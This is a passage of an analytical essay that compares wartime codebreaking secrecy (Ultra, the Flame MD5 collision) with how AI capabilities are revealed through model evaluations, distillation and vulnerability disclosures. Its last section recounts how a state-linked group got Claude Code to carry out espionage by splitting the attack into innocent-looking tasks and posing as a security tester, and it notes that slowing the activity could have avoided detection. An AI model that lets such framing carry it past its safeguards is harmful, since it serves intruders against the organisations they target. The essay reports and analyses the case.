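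Direction-finding made good cover because it was real. When a U-boat transmitted, several shore stations measured the direction of the signal, and the boat was roughly where the lines crossed. But direction-finding was least convincing as an explanation for attacks on refuelling meetings, because U-boats kept radio silence as they approached a tanker. Until June 1943 the tanker had sent out a beacon signal to guide them in. On 5 June U-boat headquarters told boats not to ask for the beacon until they had searched for two days and failed to find the tanker. This made the meetings safer, but it also removed a plausible reason for an American carrier to turn up at one. Chance was not a much better explanation, since the Germans had chosen places far from the convoy routes and out of range of land-based aircraft. Knowles admitted that in one later case, at a remote meeting place, the Americans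 had "skated on some pretty thin ice".

Estimates of how many sinkings depended on Ultra vary widely. According to the American study, radio intelligence decisively influenced most of the carrier groups' operations. By a much lower estimate, decrypts helped sink only two of the nine tankers lost that summer. The estimates may differ partly because the American study counts general knowledge as help, such as which boats were tankers and which areas they preferred. In both accounts, ordinary patrols caused many of the losses. Of the thirteen tankers the Allies sank in the year from June 1943, land-based aircraft sank four, all on their way to or from port. These losses to routine air patrols made the other sinkings easier to explain.

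### How many losses give a secret away

A reconnaissance flight or a direction-finding fix can explain one attack, but it doesn't hide how often the attacks succeed. The following example uses invented figures to show why that matters.

Suppose a navy loses 30 per cent of its convoys when nobody is reading its cipher. If an enemy reads the cipher and attacks every convoy he can, it loses 60 per cent. The navy's staff begin by putting the chance of a codebreak at 2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 49. A lost convoy is twice as likely if the enemy is reading the cipher, so each loss doubles the odds. Five losses in a row multiply them by 32:

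$$\frac{1}{49}\times\left(\frac{0.60}{0.30}\right)^{5}=\frac{32}{49}$$

Odds of 32 to 49 correspond to a probability of about 40 per cent. Many staffs would change their ciphers well before they were that sure.

Now suppose that the codebreakers' side lets enough convoys pass to keep the loss rate down to 40 per cent. Each loss now multiplies the odds by only 4/3, and five in a row multiply them by about 4.2:

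$$\frac{1}{49}\times\left(\frac{0.40}{0.30}\right)^{5}\approx\frac{4.2}{49}$$

The staff's belief rises to only about 8 per cent.

Convoys that arrive safely are evidence too, and they lower the odds. Allowing for both, unrestrained use would bring the staff to even odds after roughly 20 convoys, while rationed use would take about 170. Rationing gives up two-thirds of the extra sinkings per convoy, but before the staff reach even odds, the codebreakers' side sinks about 17 extra convoys with rationing and only 6 without it. The calculation generously assumes that the staff know their normal loss rate, even though weapons and numbers keep changing during the war.

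The Ultra rules set no such quota. Commanders had only a general instruction not to risk the source for a momentary tactical advantage.

The same arithmetic applies when the secret is used for defence. The papers by Beesly and colleagues include Jürgen Rohwer's figures for how many North Atlantic convoys the U-boats found. From June to August 1941, when Britain was reading their messages without delay, they found 4 per cent. In the second half of 1942, when it could hardly read them at all, they found 34 per cent, with only slightly more boats. On those figures, each convoy the U-boats missed had a likelihood ratio of 0.96/0.66, or about 1.45, and ten in a row would have multiplied the odds of a codebreak by more than 40. The Germans could not have done this calculation in 1941, because they did not yet have the 1942 figure. Even so, avoiding U-boats was harder to disguise than attacking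 tankers, because Britain could not use a reconnaissance flight to explain why a convoy failed to appear.

Chance sometimes hid the codebreaking even when the British did not limit their use of decrypts. In October 1941 the Allies used decrypts to steer convoy SC.48 around a line of U-boats that was still forming. One of them, U-553, met the convoy by chance on the way to its position and called in the others. They sank nine ships, so to the Germans it looked as if the patrol line had worked.

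### Flame and the forged certificate

Cryptanalysis can also produce something the victim can find and study. In May 2012 researchers in Iran, Russia and Hungary announced that they had found Flame, a spying program on computers mostly in the Middle East. Press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel. Flame spread through an office network by making an infected computer pose as Windows Update, Microsoft's service for distributing fixes, and offer the other computers a false update. Windows accepts an update only if it has a valid digital signature that traces back to Microsoft. Flame's update had one, although Microsoft had never signed it.

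The forgery depended on a weakness in MD5, a hash function. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, and different files should in practice give different hashes. Signing software signs the hash instead of the whole file. Two different files with the same hash are called a collision. If someone can make a harmless file and a harmful file that collide, a signature on the harmless one will also fit the harmful one. An MD5 hash has 128 bits, so finding a collision by trial and error would take about 2⁶⁴ attempts, or 18 billion billion.

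From 2004 onwards, mathematicians had published much faster ways to make two files with the same MD5 hash. In 2007 the Dutch cryptanalyst Marc Stevens and two colleagues showed how to take any two files the attacker chooses and calculate filler for each that gives both the same hash. Researchers had therefore long advised against using MD5 for signatures, but one of Microsoft's licensing services still used it. Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same hash. Certificates are small files that specify what a given key may sign. They got the service to sign the harmless certificate and copied the signature onto the other, which Windows would then accept as authority to sign software.

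The forged certificate contained the details its makers needed, the copied signature, and a stretch of apparently meaningless filler. Stevens could analyze it without the harmless certificate, because this kind of filler works only if it produces one of a limited number of differences between the MD5 calculations for the two files. He tested the possible differences on the forged file and found four blocks of data that fitted. From these he could work out the corresponding blocks in the missing certificate.

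From this he could tell that Flame's makers had used a collision. The differences followed a pattern that no known attack would produce, so the makers had not used his method or any other published one. Stevens and a colleague, Max Fillinger, later reconstructed much of the unpublished attack and calculated the minimum amount of computing it had needed. The certificate dated from February 2010, so its makers must have had the method by then. They must also have employed, or had help from, people who could do original research in cryptanalysis.

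In the convoy example, five losses left the victim only 40 per cent sure, but one copy of the certificate was enough to settle the matter, because an ordinary file has practically no chance of containing such a pattern. Microsoft withdrew trust in the certificates involved within a week of the announcement. But the certificate had existed for more than two years by then, so such an object reveals nothing until someone with the right skills obtains it and thinks to look.

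Flame's makers could have hidden their private method by using a published one. Stevens would still have found the forgery, but he would have learned much less about the people who made it. Making an object with a well-known method serves the same purpose as sending a reconnaissance plane before acting on a decoded message.

The day after the ambush, a Japanese search party reached the wreck of Yamamoto's bomber, but the bullet holes could not show how the pilots had known where to fly. Flame's certificate was different because the secret method had shaped the certificate itself. Both secrets were cryptanalytic, so the important distinction is between uses that have cover and uses that leave behind an object that the method shaped, rather than between codebreaking and AI. A diplomat who follows an AI system's advice is in much the same position as a general who acts on a decrypt, since other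 people can suppose that the idea was his own. An owner who hands over software or a design that only his AI could have produced is closer to Flame's makers.

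## What a secret is worth when using it may expose it

Allied commanders had orders not to risk Ultra for a momentary tactical advantage, but the orders did not specify how large an advantage would be worth the risk. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) treats broken codes, spies, double agents and new weapons as posing the same problem. Each can surprise an enemy, but using it usually risks showing him how the surprise was possible. The owner has to choose between using the resource now and saving it for a more important occasion.

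Axelrod illustrates the choice with a die. His figures fit a game in which the player pays $3.50 for each roll and can cash in once, at $3 a spot. On average, he wins $7 if he accepts the first roll and $8.25 if he waits for a 3 or higher, but he loses $3 if he holds out for a 6, because he pays for too many rolls.

The most famous claim that Britain saved Ultra for later concerns the German air raid on Coventry in November 1940. The writer Anthony Cave Brown maintained that the British deliberately did not use what they had learned from Ultra about the raid. Axelrod notes that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn dispute this.

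### A formula for the value of a secret

In 2014 *Timing of cyber conflict*, by Axelrod and Iliev, extended the game to resources that may survive being used. The paper is about ways of exploiting flaws in an adversary's computers, but the mathematics applies equally to a broken cipher. Stealth, S, is the probability that a resource used now will still be usable in the next period (a year, say). Persistence, P, is the same probability if the owner doesn't use the resource now.

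The owner knows today's stakes and how often high and low stakes occur, but not when the next important occasion will come. His best policy is to choose a threshold and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. Let q be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, and let G be the average gain when they do. The discount factor, w, reflects that people value later gains less. At w = 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90 per cent of the same gain today.

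If the owner uses the resource, he gets G now and has a chance S of still having it next period. If he waits, he gets nothing now and has a chance P of still having it. The value V of owning the resource is therefore

$$V = q\,(G + wSV) + (1-q)\,wPV$$

V appears on both sides because a resource that survives is worth as much next period as it is today. Solving for it gives

$$V = \frac{qG}{(1-wP) + qw(P-S)}$$

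The first term in the denominator, 1 − wP, accounts for the passage of time, since even an unused secret may expire. The second accounts for the extra risk from using it.

Suppose a roll of the die sets the stakes each year, with w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, and the owner waits for a 3 or more. Four of the six faces qualify, so q is 2/3, and their average, G, is 4.5. The value is 3/(0.28 + 0.24), or 5.77, which is the best he can do. Axelrod and Iliev calculated the value of every threshold for a range of stealth levels, including these:

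| Stealth (S) | Best policy | Value under that policy | Value if always used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Wait for a 3 or more | 4.29 | 3.85 |
| 0.4 | Wait for a 3 or more | 5.77 | 5.47 |
| 0.6 | Wait for a 2 or more | 7.75 | 7.61 |
| 0.8 | Always use | 12.50 | 12.50 |

At S = 0.8 using the resource is no riskier than storing it, so there is no reason to wait. Even at S = 0.1, waiting adds only about 11 per cent. The gain is larger when a few occasions matter far more than the rest. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and S is 0.1, the owner should wait for one of the top two. A rival who sees nothing suspicious in a quiet year should therefore not conclude that he is safe, because the owner of a secret may be waiting for a crisis.

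Persistence has the opposite effect on timing. When Axelrod and Iliev set stealth at half of persistence, an owner whose resource had a persistence of 0.1 did best to use it on any roll, while one whose resource would last indefinitely if unused did best to wait for a 4. A lead in AI may well be short-lived. If rivals would reach the same level within a year anyway, the owner gains little by saving his lead for a better moment.

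### Being noticed and being neutralised

S is the chance that the resource remains useful. This differs from the chance that nobody notices it, because some resources remain useful long after people have noticed them. Axelrod and Iliev say that computer espionage by the Chinese army, which China denies, was often discovered. It kept working because many targets did not keep their software up to date.

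Axelrod and Iliev's example of a resource that did not survive exposure is less clear than it first seemed. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship. China, which supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports of the rare earths used in cars and electronics, abruptly stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days. China never admitted a political purpose, but the timing left little doubt that it had one. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, and Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had wasted a lasting resource on a fairly minor dispute. But fifteen years after a cut-off that everyone had noticed, other countries had only partly removed the threat. When China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, some car factories abroad had to stop work for lack of magnets.

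Critics of the model have also confused the two ideas. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, describe stealth in terms of the chance that an adversary will "discover (and disable)" a weapon. For Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, they assume a persistence of 0.2 and a stealth of 0.8. This would make the worm four times as likely to remain usable if its owners released it as if they left it unused. The figure of 0.8 makes more sense as the chance that Iran would not notice the worm, which escaped detection for 17 months.

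Axelrod and Iliev do not separate notice from neutralisation, but it is easy to split their S in two. Let d be the chance that the adversary notices when the owner uses the resource, and L the share of its usefulness that the owner loses if so. Then

$$S = P\,(1 - dL)$$

In this example, w = 0.9 and P = 0.8 as before, and the values of d and L are invented. A codebreaker with good cover might have d = 0.02 and L = 1, so the enemy hardly ever notices, but when he does, he changes the cipher and the codebreaker loses everything. S is then 0.784, and the codebreak is worth about 11.9. A general AI system might have d = 0.9 and L = 0.1, so rivals nearly always notice but can do little about it. S is then 0.728, and the system is worth about 10.2. Rivals are 45 times as likely to notice the AI, yet it is worth only about 15 per cent less than the codebreak. Both owners do best to use what they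 have at every opportunity.

The formula slightly undervalues the AI because it deducts the 10 per cent again every time a rival notices. If rivals can discover the secret only once and the owner loses nothing more after that, the AI is worth about 11.6.

The case for secrecy depends on how much each owner would lose if he stopped hiding. With perfect concealment, both resources are worth 12.5. If the adversary notices every use, the codebreak is worth only 3.9, even when its owner sensibly waits for a 3 or more, while the AI is still worth 9.9. The codebreaker should therefore be willing to give up as much as 8.6 for perfect concealment, and the AI's owner no more than 2.6. This is a good reason for the Allies to have spent so much fuel and so many flying hours on cover, and for an AI developer to put less effort into hiding.

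This result depends heavily on L. If the AI loses half its usefulness each time a rival notices it, it is worth only about 6.1. An L of 0.1 seems reasonable for a system that designs engines or writes software, because it is hard to see what a rival could change on his own side to stop it. That is much too low for a system used mainly to break into computers, since the victims can repair the flaws it exploits. The same model can therefore have a low L in one use and a high L in another, and its owner may want to hide some uses while advertising others.

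### What else exposure can cost

So far, the only effect of exposure we have considered is that the resource becomes less useful to its owner. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that exposure has other effects, which they would count as part of the gain or loss from using the resource. When Stuxnet's code escaped from the Iranian plant, it broke a precedent against using cyberattacks for industrial sabotage. It also alerted people who run power stations and other infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere that somebody could attack them in the same way.

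Paulson and Griffin consider this omission serious enough to need a different model. Their example is the discovery that the United States had allegedly tapped the phone of the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. Losing the tap presumably mattered little compared with the damage to relations between the two countries. They also object that stakes are too vague to measure, since politicians in a polarised dispute treat every situation as high-stakes. They add that tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's. In their formula, the owner gains in each period while the weapon stays effective and loses in each period afterwards. If gains and losses are constant or change at a steady rate, the owner should release the weapon either immediately or never.

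Axelrod and Iliev's formula can include a similar term. If the owner suffers a penalty C whenever the adversary notices, the average gain from each use falls from G to G − dC. A penalty of 2, a little over half an average roll, hardly affects the codebreak, which is still worth about 11.8. But it cuts the AI's value from 10.2 to about 5.6, because rivals notice nearly every use, and the AI's owner should now wait for a 3 or more. If the penalty applies only once, on first discovery, and the loss of usefulness also happens only once, the AI is still worth about 9.7 and its owner should use it straight away. An AI owner therefore has much more reason to hide it if every use provokes rivals afresh than if they react once and get used to it.

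Rivals could also respond by working harder, which would shorten the lead. Suppose a lead has a persistence of 0.8 before exposure and 0.4 afterwards, because rivals spend more on their own research. The AI model works as well as before, but the lead, worth 12.5 with the secret safe, is now worth only 5.5, which is equivalent to an L of about 0.56. Giving AI a low L therefore assumes that rivals were already trying as hard as they could. That may be close to the truth if everyone is already spending heavily, since one more announcement would not add much to their effort. It would be badly wrong if a rival government had not yet taken AI seriously.

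*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) finds that an owner can provoke such a reaction even while trying to reassure rivals. The US Department of Defense protects its most sensitive weapons through special access programmes, and it discloses some of these to only a handful of members and staff on the congressional defence and intelligence committees. The paper suggests that the department could bar this extreme secrecy for weapons derived from AI, or promise to use such weapons only in response to aggression. But rivals might take either step as a sign that the weapons were coming, and respond by competing harder or even starting a preventive war.

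Theft and sabotage would add to the harm the owner suffers from exposure. *The Manhattan Trap* expects a rival to try espionage first and then consider force. That prospect gives the owner of a very large lead a strong reason to stay silent, whatever L may be. Exposure could also hurt the owner if legislators learned what the system could do and restricted its use. But a developer who hid the system from them and then lost the secret might face stricter rules than one who had been open from the start.

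The formula also omits the disadvantages of secrecy itself. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, argues that people who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions are likely to use it badly, and that total secrecy prevents such practice. Secrecy also makes planning harder. Most players in classified war games are not cleared for every secret programme, so they have to take the most secret weapons on trust. One American player called such weapons "magic pixie dust". Secrecy would probably hinder developers of general AI more than it hindered codebreakers. Bletchley Park could practise on the enemy's own traffic without anybody outside knowing, whereas a developer learns a lot about a model from letting many people try it on their own problems.

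### When states show what they have

The pixie dust comes from *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017), which is about weapons whose L is close to 1. Such a weapon is a secrecy-dependent capability, meaning that it loses most of its value when the adversary learns of it, because a countermeasure is available. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it. But if a state can disable an enemy's missiles through a flaw in their software, an enemy that finds out may be able to repair the flaw and make the weapon useless.

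An owner who keeps such a capability hidden cannot use it to deter anyone. If he merely announces it, the adversary may not believe him, and if he proves it, the adversary may repair the weakness it exploits. Scholars had mostly concluded that states would stay silent. Long explains in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 International Security podcast, that the choice depends on whether the owner has other ways of doing the same thing and how easily the adversary could fix the weakness. Long expects states to be most secretive about a unique capability that is easy to counter, and most willing to reveal one that has substitutes and would take the adversary years to counter. He considers the other combinations harder to predict.

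Canopy Wing was among the most secret programmes. According to East German intelligence sources, it was an American effort in the early 1980s to interfere with the Soviet Union's control of its forces, including its nuclear forces. The United States never hinted at it, apparently because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily. The story comes from East German intelligence, which suggests that the secret got out anyway.

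In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration disclosed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to show that the Soviet Union was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Interception is as passive as an intelligence method can be, and the Allies went to great lengths to hide it in the case of Enigma. But the Soviet messages were low-level voice communications, and the United States had other sources. Green and Long also think that the Soviet air defence forces were too rigid to change their procedures quickly. Whether a method is passive therefore matters less to its owner than how the other side would respond to learning of it.

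The hunt for Soviet missile submarines shows how the same state can change its policy. In the 1960s the United States could track these submarines, which gave it warning of Soviet preparations for war that it could not easily get otherwise. American officials expected the Soviets to find a remedy quickly if they learned of this ability, so they kept it secret. A spy ring led by John Walker, who served in the US Navy, then revealed it to Moscow but not to the public. The Soviets built missiles with a much longer range and kept the submarines that carried them close to home, where Soviet forces could protect them. The Americans took some time to find out what had gone wrong, and years to recover part of their ability to track the submarines.

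By the 1980s, American admirals were discussing submarine tracking openly in Congress. They had become confident that the Soviet Union would have great trouble building quiet submarines even if it knew exactly why it needed them. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain" of American industrial power and persuade them that it was too high to climb.

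A large AI lead would be one of the harder cases, because the owner could not replace it, which favours secrecy, but the adversary could not quickly counter it, which favours revealing it. If the lead rests on chips and data centres that a rival could not match for years, the owner is in a position like the US Navy's in the 1980s and might gain more from display than from surprise. If it rests on a single idea that would fit on a page, the owner is closer to the Navy's position in the 1960s.

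The best use of a secret also depends on timing. Long expects a state at war to use whatever it has. In a crisis he sees limited value in revealing a secret, because the adversary can back down, repair the weakness and return two years later. He thinks disclosure is most useful in a long peacetime rivalry, where it can change how the other side spends its money. Axelrod made part of this argument in a footnote to his 1979 article. Important occasions are rare in peacetime, he argued, and a secret may expire before the next one, so its owner has an incentive to use it to influence the other side's defence investments. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, is more optimistic about disclosure in a crisis. His report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, finds that disclosure can substitute for military action, make brinkmanship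 less risky or compensate for weakness on the battlefield.

### Copying

A rival who learns of a capability may copy it instead of countering it. David Allison and Stephen Herzog responded to Green and Long with a letter on the risks of technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states. *Correspondence* (2020) contains both the letter and Green and Long's reply.

Diffusion matters more for AI than for most of the Cold War cases. A rival that learns what an AI system can do also learns that the goal is attainable and perhaps which line of research to fund, whereas knowing that the Americans could hear its submarines did not give the Soviet Union the means to hear American ones. A paper from the University of Maryland points out that much of the technology that matters to rival armed forces now comes from private firms, which store and send it digitally, so it spreads easily.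 It adds that some of this technology speeds up innovation, so a rival who obtains it may also make later advances sooner.

Copying is also the main weakness in the comparison between an AI system, which keeps working after exposure, and a codebreak, which does not. If a rival obtains an equally good model, the first owner can still use his own to write software and design engines, but he has lost his lead, which may have been most of what he valued. A company that wants to sell a service can tolerate this loss more easily than a state that wants military superiority.

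An owner can sometimes reduce the risk by revealing what a capability does while hiding how it works. Holmes suggests that a navy could disclose enough about a long-range missile to show that it can hit ships at a given distance, but keep the technical data secret. In the 1980s the United States similarly let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect, and allegedly fed them misleading details about the technology. In 1988 the Central Intelligence Agency had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. An article in War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of the F-117 and the B-2 among the successes of American strategy late in the Cold War. An AI company that sells access to a model but keeps its training methods secret follows much the same policy.

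## What others can see when an AI capability is used outside its developer

When a company sells access to an AI model, its rivals can test the model directly by opening an account, setting it a problem and checking the answer. Germany had no such test during the Second World War, so its officers had to judge from lost tankers and missed convoys whether anyone was reading Enigma. If a developer keeps outsiders away from its model, they may still notice its effects on software that everyone shares, and if the owner uses it for spying, the targets may notice the intruder. Testing a public model takes days or weeks, whereas some hacking tools have stayed hidden for years.

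### Testing a rival's model

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and run the model. Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 this way on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of NIST, copied the weights from a public website and ran the model on its own cloud servers to test it. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI never contacted Z.ai's service. Z.ai therefore could not observe the tests, just as a German wireless operator could not observe a British listening station.

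CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with leading American models. In the test called ExploitBench, a model receives a version of the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, along with one of 41 known flaws and its repair, and has to turn the flaw into the most powerful attack it can. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 hacking puzzles. PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, asks the model to rewrite a program in another programming language. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

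| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

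All the models score near the top on the science and mathematics tests, so those tests hardly separate them, but the hacking and programming tests do. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two recent models from the American company Anthropic. On PortBench, a private test, CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. PortBench is probably the better guide, because Z.ai cannot have trained its model on tasks it had never seen.

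A similar gap appeared in the spring, when CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, on nine tests, two of which were not public. The model looked about eight months behind the American frontier on CAISI's tests, compared with about two months on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report.

To combine the results of many tests into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from research on school exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as a question. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the probability that the model solves the task is

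$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI used the results of 35 models to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. It put ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93 per cent of the time if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it half the time.

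Governments can make such measurements quickly. CAISI published its results on GLM-5.2 a month after the model came out. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took only a week to publish a first assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

But the eight-month gap is between models that their developers had released. If DeepSeek had kept a much better model for itself, CAISI's graph would have looked the same. A test of a public model shows only the minimum that its developer can do. Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on general sale, so CAISI could include it in the comparison only because Anthropic cooperated.

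### Copying from a model's answers

An outsider who can question a model can train another model on its outputs to copy part of its ability. This is called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but doing this to a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Spreading the exchanges across so many accounts kept the average below 700 per account, so many of them may have looked like ordinary customers on their own.

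On 8 September, the FBI and two other American agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had accused. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their strategy. The companies bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. If a developer blocked one route, software automatically switched to another.

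Some of the requests asked models to write out their reasoning step by step, so that a new model could learn the method as well as the answer. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The evidence has some weak points. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying, but SecureWorld points out that this was an inference and that they published no direct evidence for it. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both American models came out after that. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that AI companies and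 open-source groups often distil other people's models for legitimate purposes, so distillation alone does not prove theft.

Copying a model also does not transfer all of its abilities. The agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a public Anthropic model, to train Kimi K3. They list software engineering and mathematics among the abilities that Moonshot wanted, but not hacking. In the tests for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the most capable models gained full control of the target program on an average of 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said in April that distilled models appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the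 cost, but Kimi K3 did not match the most capable models at hacking.

Even a partial copy of an AI capability gives a rival more than the Germans could have got from Ultra. They would have learned from a stolen decrypt that Britain was reading Enigma, but it would not have helped them build a bombe.

Developers can also see signs of distillation in the accounts used for it. Many of these accounts share payment details, and some reach their maximum use on the first day. The three agencies advise developers to make their answers to suspected copiers slightly worse without telling them, because a copier who knew would switch to another account. Like a commander with a decrypt, the developer then has to act on what it knows without revealing that it knows. Copiers were already checking the quality of the answers for signs of such countermeasures, and they can now read the agencies' published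 advice.

### The repairs that followed Mythos Preview

A developer can prevent most testing and copying by not letting outsiders use the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. That is much shorter than the three to nine months that the AI Futures Project thought typical, although the model must have existed in some form before employees began using it.

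Anthropic gave the model to about fifty partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to search their own software for flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic and these partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic also searched more than a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the model found 23,019 possible flaws in those projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security experts checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

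The people who maintain the software found out first, because only they could repair it. Then users received the repairs, and anyone who read the release notes that spring could see that something had changed. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser after testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. The security training organisation SANS (2026) noted that Palo Alto Networks, a firewall company, had more than doubled its usual number of monthly security notices. The company said that, for the first time, AI models had found most of the flaws.

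Technical details came later still. By convention, a finder waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a repair if one comes sooner, so that users have time to install it. Anthropic so calls the published flaws a "lagging indicator" of what its models can do. Repairs were slow as well. According to figures that Coopersmith (2026) relayed to a public mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects by 22 May and knew of repairs for 97. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 repairs, or about 12 per cent (Anthropic, 2026).

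Outsiders had trouble connecting individual repairs with the model. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, found only 27 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public ledger in June, although the company had claimed 88 published security notices. The ledger then stayed unchanged until about September, as he recounts in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objects to the lack of detail and denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. CAISI's scores partly support Anthropic. Mythos Preview did much better than the other models on ExploitBench, but in that test the model is given the flaw's location and scored only on its ability to exploit it.

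If Anthropic had said nothing, the repairs alone would have given a rival strong evidence that AI was finding more flaws, but much weaker evidence that one company had a hidden model. A tenfold jump in one browser's repairs is very unlikely to be chance, but it might have come from a large audit or from a better way of using models already on sale. Microsoft found 16 of the flaws it repaired in May with help from its own system, which combines several models, and Anthropic's customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

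Anthropic also chose to have the flaws repaired. If the company had wanted to break into other people's computers, it would have told nobody about the flaws, and the release notes would not have mentioned them. The episode supports the objection for an owner who wants to defend software that other people maintain, since he has to tell them what to fix, but it provides little evidence about an owner who wants to attack.

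On 22 June, eleven weeks after the announcement, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months, not years, and urged companies to repair flaws faster. CyberScoop noted that the agencies cited no classified sources. They may have had some, but they could have reached the same view from public reports. Anthropic had written a month earlier that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

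One of them came close within weeks of the warning. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting flaws. It scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, according to news.baeke.info (2026). CAISI had measured 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview, though the set-ups differed and the scores are only roughly comparable. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 had by then reached 78 per cent, so Z.ai had almost matched what Anthropic could do in February but was still behind its August capability.

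### An espionage campaign on a rented model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed the group worked for the Chinese state. The group broke into a small number of its targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

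The group divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. It also told Claude that it was working for a security firm testing its clients' defences. This worked for a while, but the activity went on long enough to set off Anthropic's monitoring in mid-September. Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the accounts, banned them and warned the organisations affected. Some security specialists later complained that the company had published none of the technical details they needed to look for the same intruders on their own networks.

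The company that rented the model to the spies kept records of what they asked it to do, but the victims could see much less. The group relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools. Human intruders use them too, so finding them on a network was almost no evidence that AI was involved. The speed was more unusual, since Claude often made several requests a second. A more patient group could have slowed the attack to a human pace, just as a commander can let some convoys pass to hide a codebreak.

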